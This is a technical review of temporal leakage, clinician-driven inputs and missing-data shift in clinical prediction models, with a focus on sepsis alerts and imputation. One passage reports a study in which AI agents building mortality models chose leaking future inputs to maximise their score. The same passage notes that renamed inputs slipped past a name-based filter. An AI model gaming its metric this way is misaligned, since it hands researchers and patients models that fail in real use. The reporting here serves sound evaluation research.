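At six hours, the model trained on backdated diagnoses had an AUROC of 0.965 on backdated test data and 0.642 on available data. Only the test data changed, so the backdated test data inflated the AUROC by 0.323. The model trained on clean data scored 0.829 on the same available data, so training on backdated diagnoses lowered the AUROC by 0.188.

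Comparing the two models' own test results would hide most of this. The gap between 0.965 and 0.829 is only 0.136, because it equals the inflation minus the training loss (0.323 − 0.188, allowing for rounding). A team that chose the model with the higher test result would also get the one that does much worse in use.

Correcting the test data alone would not fix the model. When the training data includes codes for cardiac arrest and palliative care, the model can predict most deaths from them, so it probably learns little from weaker early signs. In live use, those codes are absent and only the weaker signs are available. Retraining the model on only the data available at the time of prediction recovers the lost performance without new patients or a better algorithm.

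The difference is even clearer in the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is nearly the same measure as average precision. Ranking the patients at random would give an AUPRC of about 0.032. On the data available at six hours, the model trained on clean data scored 0.222 and the model trained on backdated codes scored 0.071, although the second model had scored 0.654 when its test data also included backdated codes.

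The exact figures may not carry over to other models, because backdating every diagnosis is an extreme form of the fault and a more flexible algorithm might respond differently. The choice of patients also uses future information, since nobody knows six hours into a stay that it will last 72 hours. The cohort leaves out everyone who died or went home sooner, so 0.829 is not an estimate for all new admissions. This affects all the rules equally, so it does not explain the differences between them.

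### Results filed under the time of collection

Some timing errors do less damage. Yang and colleagues trained a model with event-time filtering, which let it use a blood test as soon as the nurse had drawn the blood. Its AUROC on available data was within 0.012 of that of the model trained with availability filtering.

One reason is that few results are pending at any moment. Another is that the model used counts of codes instead of measured values. If a lactate result was still pending, event-time filtering added one to the number of lactate tests but did not reveal whether the lactate was high. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models that use measured values.

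*TWICE* (2026), which presents a model that simulates intensive care patients, includes a similar check with a similar limitation. Its data contained markers showing that a note of a certain type existed, and 10.15% of these had timestamps earlier than the note's creation. Moving every marker to the time staff first filed the note lowered the average AUROC across 44 prediction tasks from 0.8444 to 0.8434. But the markers contain none of the note's text, which would hold most of the leaked information.

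Event-time filtering probably does more harm soon after admission, when more of the data are pending. Even at 24 hours, *MILM* found that the pending results were mostly from blood drawn near the end of the period, and the latest measurements are often the most useful for predicting what happens next. The filtering also does more harm with sources that deliver data slowly. When Li and colleagues switched to availability times, they lost 19.3% of radiology reports but only 2.7% of laboratory results, and their diagnosis model's F1 score (which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity) fell from 0.546 to 0.512.

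The danger is greatest when the late result is almost enough to identify the outcome by itself. For the invented patient, the blood culture is only one item among dozens, but it alone would give a sepsis model most of the answer. Event-time filtering can therefore be unsafe even when only a small share of all results is pending.

### Length of stay and other facts about the whole stay

Some inputs get past a time filter because they are not dated events. *Variable-aware representation* describes a case from the researchers' own work. They had correctly restricted vital signs and laboratory results to the first 48 hours of intensive care. An audit of an earlier version then found that the model also received the total length of the intensive care stay, which was stored alongside age and sex as if it were a fixed patient characteristic. Longer stays were associated with death, so this input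 gave the model information about the outcome.

The team removed the leak, withdrew the earlier results and reported new ones. The corrected model had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.900 on Boston patients from different periods, slightly below gradient boosting, a standard method for tabular data. The team also changed how the model represents each measurement, so the new scores do not show how much the leak had contributed to the earlier results.

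Length of stay can also leak without being an input. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common way of preparing data for a sepsis model, in which records run from admission to onset for patients with sepsis and from admission to discharge for patients without it. Time since admission then helps to separate the two groups, as do events typical of the last days of a stay, such as coming off a ventilator. Every item may have a correct timestamp, but information about which patients were close to discharge would not be available in live use.

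Such leaks may become more common as researchers let AI agents build their models. Bao and colleagues asked agents to predict deaths in hospital from a set of inputs, some of which, such as length of stay and procedures, leaked information from the future. In September 2026, agents based on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra chose leaking inputs in all ten of their runs when their only goal was a high score. Neither did so in any of ten runs when the instructions said that the model had to work at admission. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaks with or without that instruction. Two older models tested in August still chose leaking inputs when given the instruction, DeepSeek-chat in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four.

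A simple selection algorithm with no language model also picked the leaking inputs, so the cause is choosing inputs to get a high score on data that contain leaks. Human researchers who compete on the same scores are also tempted to use such inputs. A filter that looked for suspicious names missed the leaking inputs once they had been given harmless names, but a check that traced each input to its source column still caught them.

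Leakage may not noticeably change a model's AUROC, so a believable AUROC is no evidence that the model is free of leakage. In an earlier analysis by the same team, adding the leaking inputs raised the AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444, and Bao and colleagues consistently found much smaller changes in AUROC.

### Why date filters do not clean clinical text

A clinical note may contain information from after its recorded time. Doctors often write up a visit hours later, and the record may file the note under the time of the visit. Even a prediction made at discharge, such as the risk of readmission, can use future information if the doctor finishes the discharge summary the next day. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), a system that searches patient records to answer clinical questions, therefore uses a note only if staff had stored it by prediction time.

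Researchers who use discharge summaries for earlier predictions often try to remove the parts that reveal the outcome. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) removes everything from the first heading such as "Discharge Diagnosis" onwards, but it keeps the "Brief Hospital Course" section, which recounts what happened during the stay. The remaining text therefore still contains much of the future information that should be unavailable to any prediction made during that stay.

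Even the section on what happened before the patient reached hospital can reflect later information, because its author usually knows the diagnosis by the time of writing. To measure this effect, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV and asked the models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

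| Description of the patient | Correct diagnoses | Correct after deleting diagnosis terms |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival record plus earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| AI-written summary of the time before hospital | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

A filter had already rejected AI-written summaries that stated the diagnosis. Deleting diagnosis terms from all the descriptions lowered every score by a few points but left the gaps between the scores unchanged. Other words still pointed to the diagnosis, such as "melena", a term for black stools, which suggest bleeding in the gut.

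Leakage explains only part of the gap. An emergency doctor also asks about symptoms and may well hear about the black stools, but MIMIC-IV has no notes that emergency doctors wrote at the time. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps of 14 and 20 percentage points as upper limits on the effect of hindsight. They recommend building test cases from what staff documented on arrival, or at least reporting a score on that information next to the main result.

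Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, try to recover the order of events from an account written afterwards. A language model splits the text about the hospital stay into separate events, each with an exact quotation and the day on which the information became knowable. If the day is uncertain, they use the latest plausible one, so that mistakes hide information from the tested system instead of leaking it. They also withhold the doctors' assessments and plans. The method deals with the dates, but whoever wrote the original text still chose which details to mention after learning how the case ended.

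Even notes written before the prediction is made can state the outcome that clinicians expect. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of 1,956 spine surgery patients would go home the next day. Notes from the day of the operation contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", and the model relied heavily on them. The team identified the most influential words, masked the ones that were on a list of discharge terms wherever they appeared in the training notes, and retrained the model.

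After the team masked the discharge terms, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.85, while the Brier score improved from 0.093 to 0.071. The model found 57% of next-day discharges, down from 68%. The team did not test masking random words, so the better calibration may not come from removing the discharge terms in particular.

The date filter may have let in information from the future. For patients who went home the day after surgery, the team kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, the paper describes removing only the notes from the day before discharge onwards, which would keep several days of notes for a patient who stayed a week. A note from the third day after surgery shows that the patient was not discharged on the first day. Elsewhere the paper says that all the notes came from the day of surgery, so its description of the filter may be imprecise.

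A companion paper, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026), combined masked notes with tabular data. Three of its four models predicted no next-day discharges at the usual threshold of 50%. The paper attributes this to the masking, but the published figures suggest another cause. Those three models were right about 96% of the time, which means only about 4% of the patients in that test went home the next day. The share was 22% in the test without masking, so the two tests apparently differed in more than the masking.

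It is also doubtful that "anticipate discharge tomorrow" counts as temporal leakage. If a surgeon signs that note at 18:00, both timing conditions allow a model running at 20:00 to use it, and the model would also have it in live use. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that masking can remove such legitimate planning information. A better objection is that the model may only be repeating the surgeon's plan, which is one reason *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that a ban on information from the future is not enough.

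## Does the model know anything the clinicians do not already know?

If orders for a lactate and a blood culture trigger a sepsis alert at 03:00, the alert adds nothing to what the invented patient's doctor already suspects. A model that uses no information from the future can therefore still warn too late to help.

Most of the evidence on this problem concerns sepsis. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive, so a warning is most useful before doctors have started treatment.

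### How much the orders reveal on their own

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) separates data that depend on a clinician's decision from data that describe the patient's body. For example, a doctor's order for an unusual test is the first kind of data, and the test result is the second.

In one study, researchers tested how well models could perform using clinicians' decisions alone. They trained the models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals, using demographic details, the circumstances of admission and the services the hospital billed for on the first calendar day. The models had no vital signs, notes or laboratory results, so they could use the fact that a patient was tested for heart damage, but not the result.

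| Outcome | AUROC from billed services | AUROC from full records (earlier benchmark) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission in 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison shows that a model could reach most of the benchmark's accuracy without any measurements from the patient. It does not prove that models with full records rely on orders. The benchmark also came from two other hospitals and used a full 24 hours of data, so the differences do not measure exactly what results and notes add.

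A model that relies on orders can also mislead. A doctor may rule out a dangerous condition after a normal test result, but Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that the model may still report a high risk because the test was ordered.

### The original Epic sepsis model

Epic's original sepsis model is a logistic regression whose inputs include antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis. They used the scores the live system produced every 20 minutes between 2018 and 2020, so the results include any loss of accuracy from late data.

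The team treated the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The team then took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off and repeated the calculation with earlier cut-offs. Sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) are for Michigan's alert threshold.

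| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 includes scores calculated after patients had developed sepsis, which are useless as predictions. With the earliest cut-off, the positive predictive value was about the same as the share of all hospital stays that involved sepsis, so patients with an alert were about as likely to develop sepsis as patients in general.

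Of the four orders, the blood culture order had the largest effect on the AUROC. Counting only the scores from before that order lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection. Counting only the scores from before the order for fluids lowered it just to 0.61, but only 29% of the sepsis patients had such an order, and it typically came after they had met the sepsis criteria.

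### Could the fall simply come from having less data?

The model also had less data at the earlier cut-off. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues checked in two ways whether this explains the fall.

Among sepsis patients divided into five groups by how many orders they had when clinicians first acted, the model did worse in every group when its data was cut off before treatment than when it was cut off later. This is weak evidence because, even within a group, the later cut-off gives the model more data.

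The better check is a comparison model that uses vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and earlier visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Missing orders cannot explain the comparison model's loss, which suggests that more than half of the Epic model's loss came from the earlier cut-off itself. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the Epic model depended on clinicians' suspicion.

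The scoring method probably lowered the figures too. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV, applied it to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin, and scored it in several ways. The AUROC was 0.67 when they counted every hourly prediction and 0.61 when they counted only one prediction per patient, six hours before onset.

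Taking each patient's highest score, as the Michigan team did, creates a bias if patients without sepsis have more scores, because having more scores makes a high maximum more likely by chance. When Do and colleagues cut the records of patients without sepsis to lengths typical of the sepsis patients, the AUROC calculated from highest scores rose by 0.08 in Berlin and by 0.04 on MIMIC-IV.

At Michigan, half of the patients without sepsis stayed longer than 86 hours, long enough for about 260 scores. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, after about 15 scores. Patients without sepsis therefore had more chances to get a high score. A model with no ability would have an AUROC below 0.5 under those conditions, so the model's 0.47 may reflect a little real ability. But clinicians would still have received the false alarms, and four in five sepsis patients had no alert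 before someone acted.

The original model also gave little warning at other hospitals. At two county emergency departments in 2023, its alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes, and only about half came before sepsis began.

### An onset time that depends on treatment

Lead time is the interval between an alert and the onset of sepsis, but no clinician records the moment of onset. Researchers calculate that moment afterwards from the completed record, usually using the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a suspected infection and new organ damage.

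In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) count an infection as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, starting between 72 hours before and 24 hours after the culture order. They define organ damage as a rise of at least two points on a standard score at any time from 48 hours before the suspected infection to 24 hours after it.

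The outcome therefore consists partly of clinicians' actions. A model that uses culture orders or antibiotics as inputs is given part of the outcome it is supposed to predict. If a model correctly flags sepsis in a patient whom doctors never treat for it, the patient does not meet the definition and the alert counts as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out untreated cases.

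The calculated onset may also be later than when treatment should start. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) showed 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8).

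*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) describes a public dataset that many researchers use to train models, which marks patients as positive from six hours before the estimated onset of sepsis. If the survey's average applied to this dataset, a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would first alert clinicians an hour after they wanted to start treatment.

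The seven-hour figure may be too high for ordinary practice. People answering a survey about sepsis probably think of it sooner than doctors with a full ward do, and there were only eight cases. At Michigan, doctors ordered antibiotics a median of 55 minutes before patients met the criteria, though under a different definition of sepsis.

The choice of sepsis definition also changes a model's measured accuracy. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same scores from 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.85 with a definition meant for public health surveillance, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.94 with one based on US quality reporting. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen,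 Foster and colleagues found that even small differences in how researchers interpret Sepsis-3 can change a model's measured performance.

### Epic's reply and the newer model

An Epic spokesperson responded to the Michigan results by telling Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the same model had reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and given antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. If the model caused these improvements, they would matter more than any AUROC.

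The 44% comes from a comparison of patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues point out that the hospital identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff who pay more attention to sepsis may diagnose more mild cases. Adding mild cases lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

Epic has also replaced the model with version 2, released in 2022, which uses many decision trees and which hospitals can train on their own patients. When a review of outside tests found an average AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, the company replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, as reported in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* (2026). That is fair for version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, according to figures Epic gave Wong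 and colleagues.

Three studies from 2026 tested version 2. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 visits in four US health systems where staff could see the alerts. Dutta and colleagues ran the model without showing its scores to clinicians. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues did the same at three hospitals around Boston. All the figures below use the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis.

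| Study | Trained on local patients | AUROC, highest score per visit | AUROC, individual predictions | Median lead time before onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 (next 4 hours) | 1.9–10.3 hours |
| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 3.4 hours |
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) | 2 hours |

The lead times cover only patients the model flagged before onset, so they leave out every missed case. They also depend on the alert threshold. The 3.4-hour lead time in Massachusetts was measured at a threshold that flagged 21% of all visits, and about eight in nine of the flagged visits did not involve sepsis.

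Wong and colleagues also repeated the Michigan test with the cut-off moved to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At the University of Michigan, where the original model had scored 0.47, version 2 scored 0.80. Among the patients it flagged correctly, its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems.

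Part of the rise from 0.47 to 0.80 comes from differences between the studies rather than a better model. The newer study used a different definition of sepsis and included emergency patients who went home the same day, who are easy to rank as safe. Half of the Michigan patients without sepsis in that study stayed less than 17 hours, so they had far fewer chances of a high score. But version 2 also did better than the original on the same patients at all four systems, before and after the change of cut-off, so some of the rise does come from a better model.

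The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases therefore caught about 42% of the total.

Dutta and colleagues report no significant decline before treatment either, but for Sepsis-3 their test could hardly have found one. They set onset at the first culture or antibiotics, so every prediction before onset already preceded both. Excluding predictions made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. But precision improved, which suggests that sepsis was more common in the group this analysis covered, so the two AUROCs may not be comparable. The quality-reporting definition gives a fairer test because its onset does not depend on cultures or antibiotics.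 Under that definition, the AUROC fell only slightly.

The AUROC of 0.62 for individual predictions is low partly because the test was harder. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, so giving patients higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins, did not raise it. This model was also not trained on local patients.

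Tuttle and colleagues simulated a common way of reducing alarms, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

### Should predictions made after the first order count?

The Michigan test may be too strict, because an order is only a rough sign of what a doctor thinks. Lactate was the first of the four orders in 47% of stays with sepsis, and a doctor may order it without being ready to treat. An alert might then persuade the doctor to give antibiotics immediately instead of waiting for the lactate result. The Michigan test can also be too lenient, since doctors may suspect sepsis for some time before they order anything.

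The original model still performed poorly with a looser cut-off. When Kamran and colleagues ignored tests and counted all scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

Predictions after the first order may still help doctors prioritize patients. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) used two models to sort 34,087 patients by how likely they were to have sepsis and to go into shock. About 40% fell into a "possible sepsis" group. Very few developed sepsis, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcomes. Such a model might identify patients who can safely wait for test results. However, doctors had chosen when to treat each patient, so the comparison cannot prove that waiting is safe.

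Hospitals can also use predictions that merely reflect clinicians' judgement. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using them to plan staffing and beds, since managers need to know how many patients are seriously ill, but not before the doctors do.

Each of these uses needs its own test. For early warning, the Michigan cut-off is reasonable, as long as researchers also correct for different lengths of stay. Another option is to count how many overlooked cases a model finds. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (2024) did this by separately examining sepsis patients for whom staff had ordered neither a sepsis screen nor a blood culture within 30 minutes of triage (the first assessment on arrival).

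If the model will be used to decide whom to treat first, researchers should test it only on patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, because including everyone else makes the task look easier than it is. In the Massachusetts data, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

If the alerts are meant to speed up treatment that doctors are already considering, the relevant measure is the time from the first order to the first dose of antibiotics, with and without alerts. The evidence for the original Epic model conflicts. Epic cites a reduction of about 40 minutes in the time to antibiotics, while Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation that found no improvement.

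## Why does a missing value mean something different in live data?

At 03:00 the invented patient has a blank under lactate in the model's input table because her blood is still in the laboratory. A patient with a sprained ankle has the same blank because no doctor saw a reason to order the test. If the model receives only the blanks, it cannot distinguish these two patients, although the first is probably much sicker.

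A value can be missing for at least four reasons:

| Why the value is missing | Example at 03:00 | What the completed record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Never ordered | The doctor saw no need for a lactate test | Still a blank |
| Ordered but pending | The blood is in the laboratory | A value |
| Measured but not entered | The nurse has the blood pressure on paper | Usually a value |
| Lost in transfer | The result is in the record, but the live feed failed to deliver it | A value |

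By the time researchers receive the data, most blanks of the last three kinds have been filled in. A model trained on completed records therefore learns what a blank means mainly from patients who weren't tested, but in live use its input can include all four kinds.

Completed records also lack information that never reached the hospital. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a US healthcare provider whose records showed a COVID-19 vaccination for only 40.5% of 121,329 adults, in a region where at least three quarters of adults had received one. Many of the others had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or another site that did not report it to the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump with no change in the patients.

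### How much the absence of a test can predict

Informative missingness means that the absence of a value carries information about the patient or their care. Doctors order most tests because something worries them, so patients without a test are usually healthier.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this effect for 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test, whatever its result, was associated with survival three years later for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and more likely to survive for the other 22, which include cholesterol and other check-up tests.

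The team then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient last had that test). For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction of survival from age, sex and race. In 118 of these (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Few people have blood drawn at 4 a.m. unless they are already ill in hospital.

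Agniel and colleagues found that clinical setting explained some of this contrast, which is partly between inpatients and people visiting a clinic. The effect may be smaller among inpatients on a single night, but it also appears over short periods. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026), laboratory results were available within three hours for 83.4% of visits overall and for 95.7% of visits that led to intensive care or death. These figures imply that the risk of those outcomes was about 0.6% for visits without results and 2.6% for visits with them. Availability also varied by race, from 79.4% for Black patients to 84.9% for White patients, so a missing result may not mean the same thing in every group.

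A missing value is sometimes a sign that a patient is in a serious condition. In *Prediction with Missing Data*, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) studied 678 accident victims at a trauma centre in Bordeaux. Information on low blood oxygen was missing for 32.7% of patients with severe injuries and 13.7% of the others, perhaps because staff were too busy treating the worst cases to write it down. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip an oxygen reading in patients who look well, which would produce the opposite pattern.

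### A worked example with lactate

Suppose a very simple model is trained on 1,000 completed hospital records, and its only input is whether a lactate result is present. Of the 200 patients with a result, 40 deteriorated, and of the 800 without one, 8 did. The model learns to predict a risk of 20% for a patient with a result and 1% for a patient without one.

The hospital then runs the model live on 1,000 patients just like these. Half of the 200 results are pending, and the delay is unrelated to how the patient will do. As a result, 100 patients move into the blank group, and 20 of them will deteriorate.

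| Data | Lactate | Patients | Deteriorate | Actual risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | Result | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| Completed | Blank | 800 | 8 | 1% | 1% |
| Live | Result | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Live | Blank | 900 | 28 | 3.1% | 1% |

The model now predicts that 9 of the 900 patients with a blank will deteriorate, but 28 do. Of the 48 patients who deteriorate, 28 receive the 1% score, up from 8. If the hospital sets its alert threshold between the two scores, sensitivity falls from 83% to 42%. The AUROC falls from 0.83 to 0.67, counting ties as half. Positive predictive value stays at 20%, so a hospital that only checks what share of its alerts were correct would miss the problem.

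Raising the prediction for a blank to 3.1% would fix the calibration but not the ranking, because the 100 patients with pending results would still get the same prediction as the 800 untested patients. If the model also received the orders as input, it could predict 20% for the pending group and 1% for the untested group. That would restore all the lost accuracy, since this model never used the lactate values. But the orders add only the doctor's suspicion, so the recovered information may not help the doctor who placed the order.

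*MILM* tested this on real intensive care data by hiding every value that was still pending at 24 hours. For deaths in hospital, removing the pending items completely lowered the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.795, while removing only their values and keeping their names and times lowered it to 0.803. For length of stay, keeping the names and times gave a slightly worse result than removing the items completely (0.771 against 0.776). These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. This version of the model was also first trained on records with every value removed, and a version without that step gained almost nothing from the names and times of pending items.

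### When the blanks change but the patients do not

In the lactate example, the patients and their outcomes follow the same distribution in both datasets, and only the blanks differ. Zhou and colleagues call this missingness shift. Let X be a patient's true values, Y the outcome, and ξ a mask with a 1 for each visible value and a 0 for each hidden one. The model receives X multiplied by the mask, written X̃ = X ⊙ ξ. Missingness shift between the training data (s, for source) and the live data (t, for target) means that

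P_s(X, Y) = P_t(X, Y), but P_s(ξ | ·) ≠ P_t(ξ | ·)

Late data can cause missingness shift even if clinical practice stays the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a similar problem that arises when changes in clinical practice alter what staff record and when.

Whether the model needs correcting depends on why values are missing. Statisticians distinguish three classes:

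- **Missing completely at random:** the gap has nothing to do with the patient, as when a data transfer fails for everyone.
- **Missing at random:** the gap depends only on recorded data. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, give the example of a missing height that is related to the patient's recorded weight and sex.
- **Missing not at random:** the gap depends on something unrecorded, often the missing value itself. Their example is a lactate test that a clinician does not order because the result would probably be normal.

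Zhou and colleagues prove that the shift does little harm if the model can see which values are missing and the gaps are either completely random or depend only on inputs that are always recorded. Any given combination of values and blanks then carries the same risk in both datasets:

P_s(Y | X̃, ξ) = P_t(Y | X̃, ξ)

*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) shows that a flexible model is guaranteed to need no correction only if the gaps are harmless in both training and use. Even then, it would be less accurate on patients with more blanks. The lactate example does not meet this condition because the blanks in the training data were not random, although the pending results are. This is why the risk for a blank rises from 1% to 3.1%.

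Missing values can do more damage if a dataset stores them as zeros, because "no diagnosis recorded" then looks the same as "no disease". In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, two inputs carry identical information. During training the first is almost always missing, so a linear model learns to rely on the second. Once the model is in use, the second is almost always missing, and the model does no better than guessing the average outcome for everyone.

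### Correcting for the shift, and where hospital data get in the way

Zhou and colleagues also propose a correction. If 25% of patients have a condition on record, nobody can tell from the records alone whether 25% have it and nothing is missing, or 50% have it and half the entries are missing. But the correction needs only the relative rate of missingness between the two datasets. For input *j*, this is

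r_j = 1 − P_t(X̃_j ≠ 0) / P_s(X̃_j ≠ 0)

Lactate results are present for 20% of patients in the completed records and 10% in the live data, so r = 1 − 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. Researchers delete half of the lactate values from the training data at random and retrain the model. This leaves 900 blanks, of which an average of 28 belong to patients who deteriorated, so the new model correctly learns a risk of 3.1% for patients without a lactate result. The method does not need outcomes from the live data.

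The theory behind the correction assumes that patients and outcomes follow the same distribution in both datasets, and that each value goes missing at a fixed rate, independently of the patient and of other values. Deleting values from the training data also works only if the live data have more gaps, because deletion cannot fill in values that nobody recorded.

In a hospital, whether a result is pending is probably not independent of whether the patient deteriorates. A result is more likely to be pending if staff drew the blood recently, and they may well draw blood more often from patients who are getting worse. Suppose results are pending for 30 of the 40 tested patients who deteriorate and 70 of the 160 who don't. Half of all results are pending, as before, so the correction would be the same. The retrained model would predict a 3.1% risk of deterioration for a patient with a blank and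 20% for a patient with a result, but the actual risks would be 4.2% and 10%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the correction on data from two hospitals in eICU, a US intensive care database. They trained a linear model to predict deaths at one hospital and applied it at the other. Deleting values made the predictions worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.593 to 0.555 in one direction and from 0.576 to 0.511 in the other. They point out that the two hospitals probably had different kinds of patients, and that doctors may choose tests according to the patient's condition. Comparing stored and live data for the same patients would remove the first problem but not the second, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the correction would help with late data.

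### Which gaps a live system can fill

Many algorithms need a number in every cell, so developers fill the gaps with estimates, which is called imputation. An imputation method that works on completed records may be unusable on live data.

| Method | Can a live system compute it? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | Yes, if an earlier value has arrived | The value may be out of date |
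| Backward filling | Only from values that have already arrived | On completed records, it can copy in future results |
| Average from the training data | Yes | It ignores the individual patient |
| Model-based imputation | Yes, with a saved model that runs fast enough | Some software refits the model for every new patient |
| Missingness indicator | Yes | It usually merges the four kinds of blank |

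Carrying the last value forward is simple and often works well. Digitale and colleagues compared six ways of handling missing values, using data from 886 children in intensive care in San Francisco. They built a complete dataset, deleted values in various patterns, and predicted whether each child would come off the ventilator successfully. Carrying the last value forward restored the deleted values most accurately and generally gave the best predictions, although the average gain over other methods was only 1.28%.

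The design may have favoured this method, because the team had filled many of the original gaps by drawing a line between neighbouring measurements. The method still restored values best when the team counted only values that staff had recorded. But the training and test data had the same pattern of gaps, so the team did not test what happens when the pattern changes.

Copying the last value also works better for some tests than others. In *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026), which predicted a week of laboratory results from the two weeks before, the last value had a smaller average error than the mean for 11 of 13 tests, but a larger one for potassium and glucose. *LabTOP* (2025), a model that predicts laboratory results, had its clearest advantage over copying the last value when that value was more than 24 hours old.

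On completed records, researchers must carry forward the last value that had arrived, not the last one measured.

Backward filling copies a later value into an earlier gap. For the invented patient, filling the 03:00 blank with the lactate result from 03:05 would be temporal leakage. Filling a gap at 01:00 with a reading from 02:00 is harmless if that reading was in the record by 03:00. Drawing a line between two measurements also causes leakage if the second arrived after the prediction. Digitale and colleagues could interpolate this way because they were building a test dataset, but a live system doesn't have the next value yet.

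Model-based imputation estimates a missing value from the patient's other data. A live system can do this if the developers save the imputation model and provide it along with the prediction model. Digitale and colleagues used *mice*, a common package that refits part of its model on every call, and judged it too slow for real-time use.

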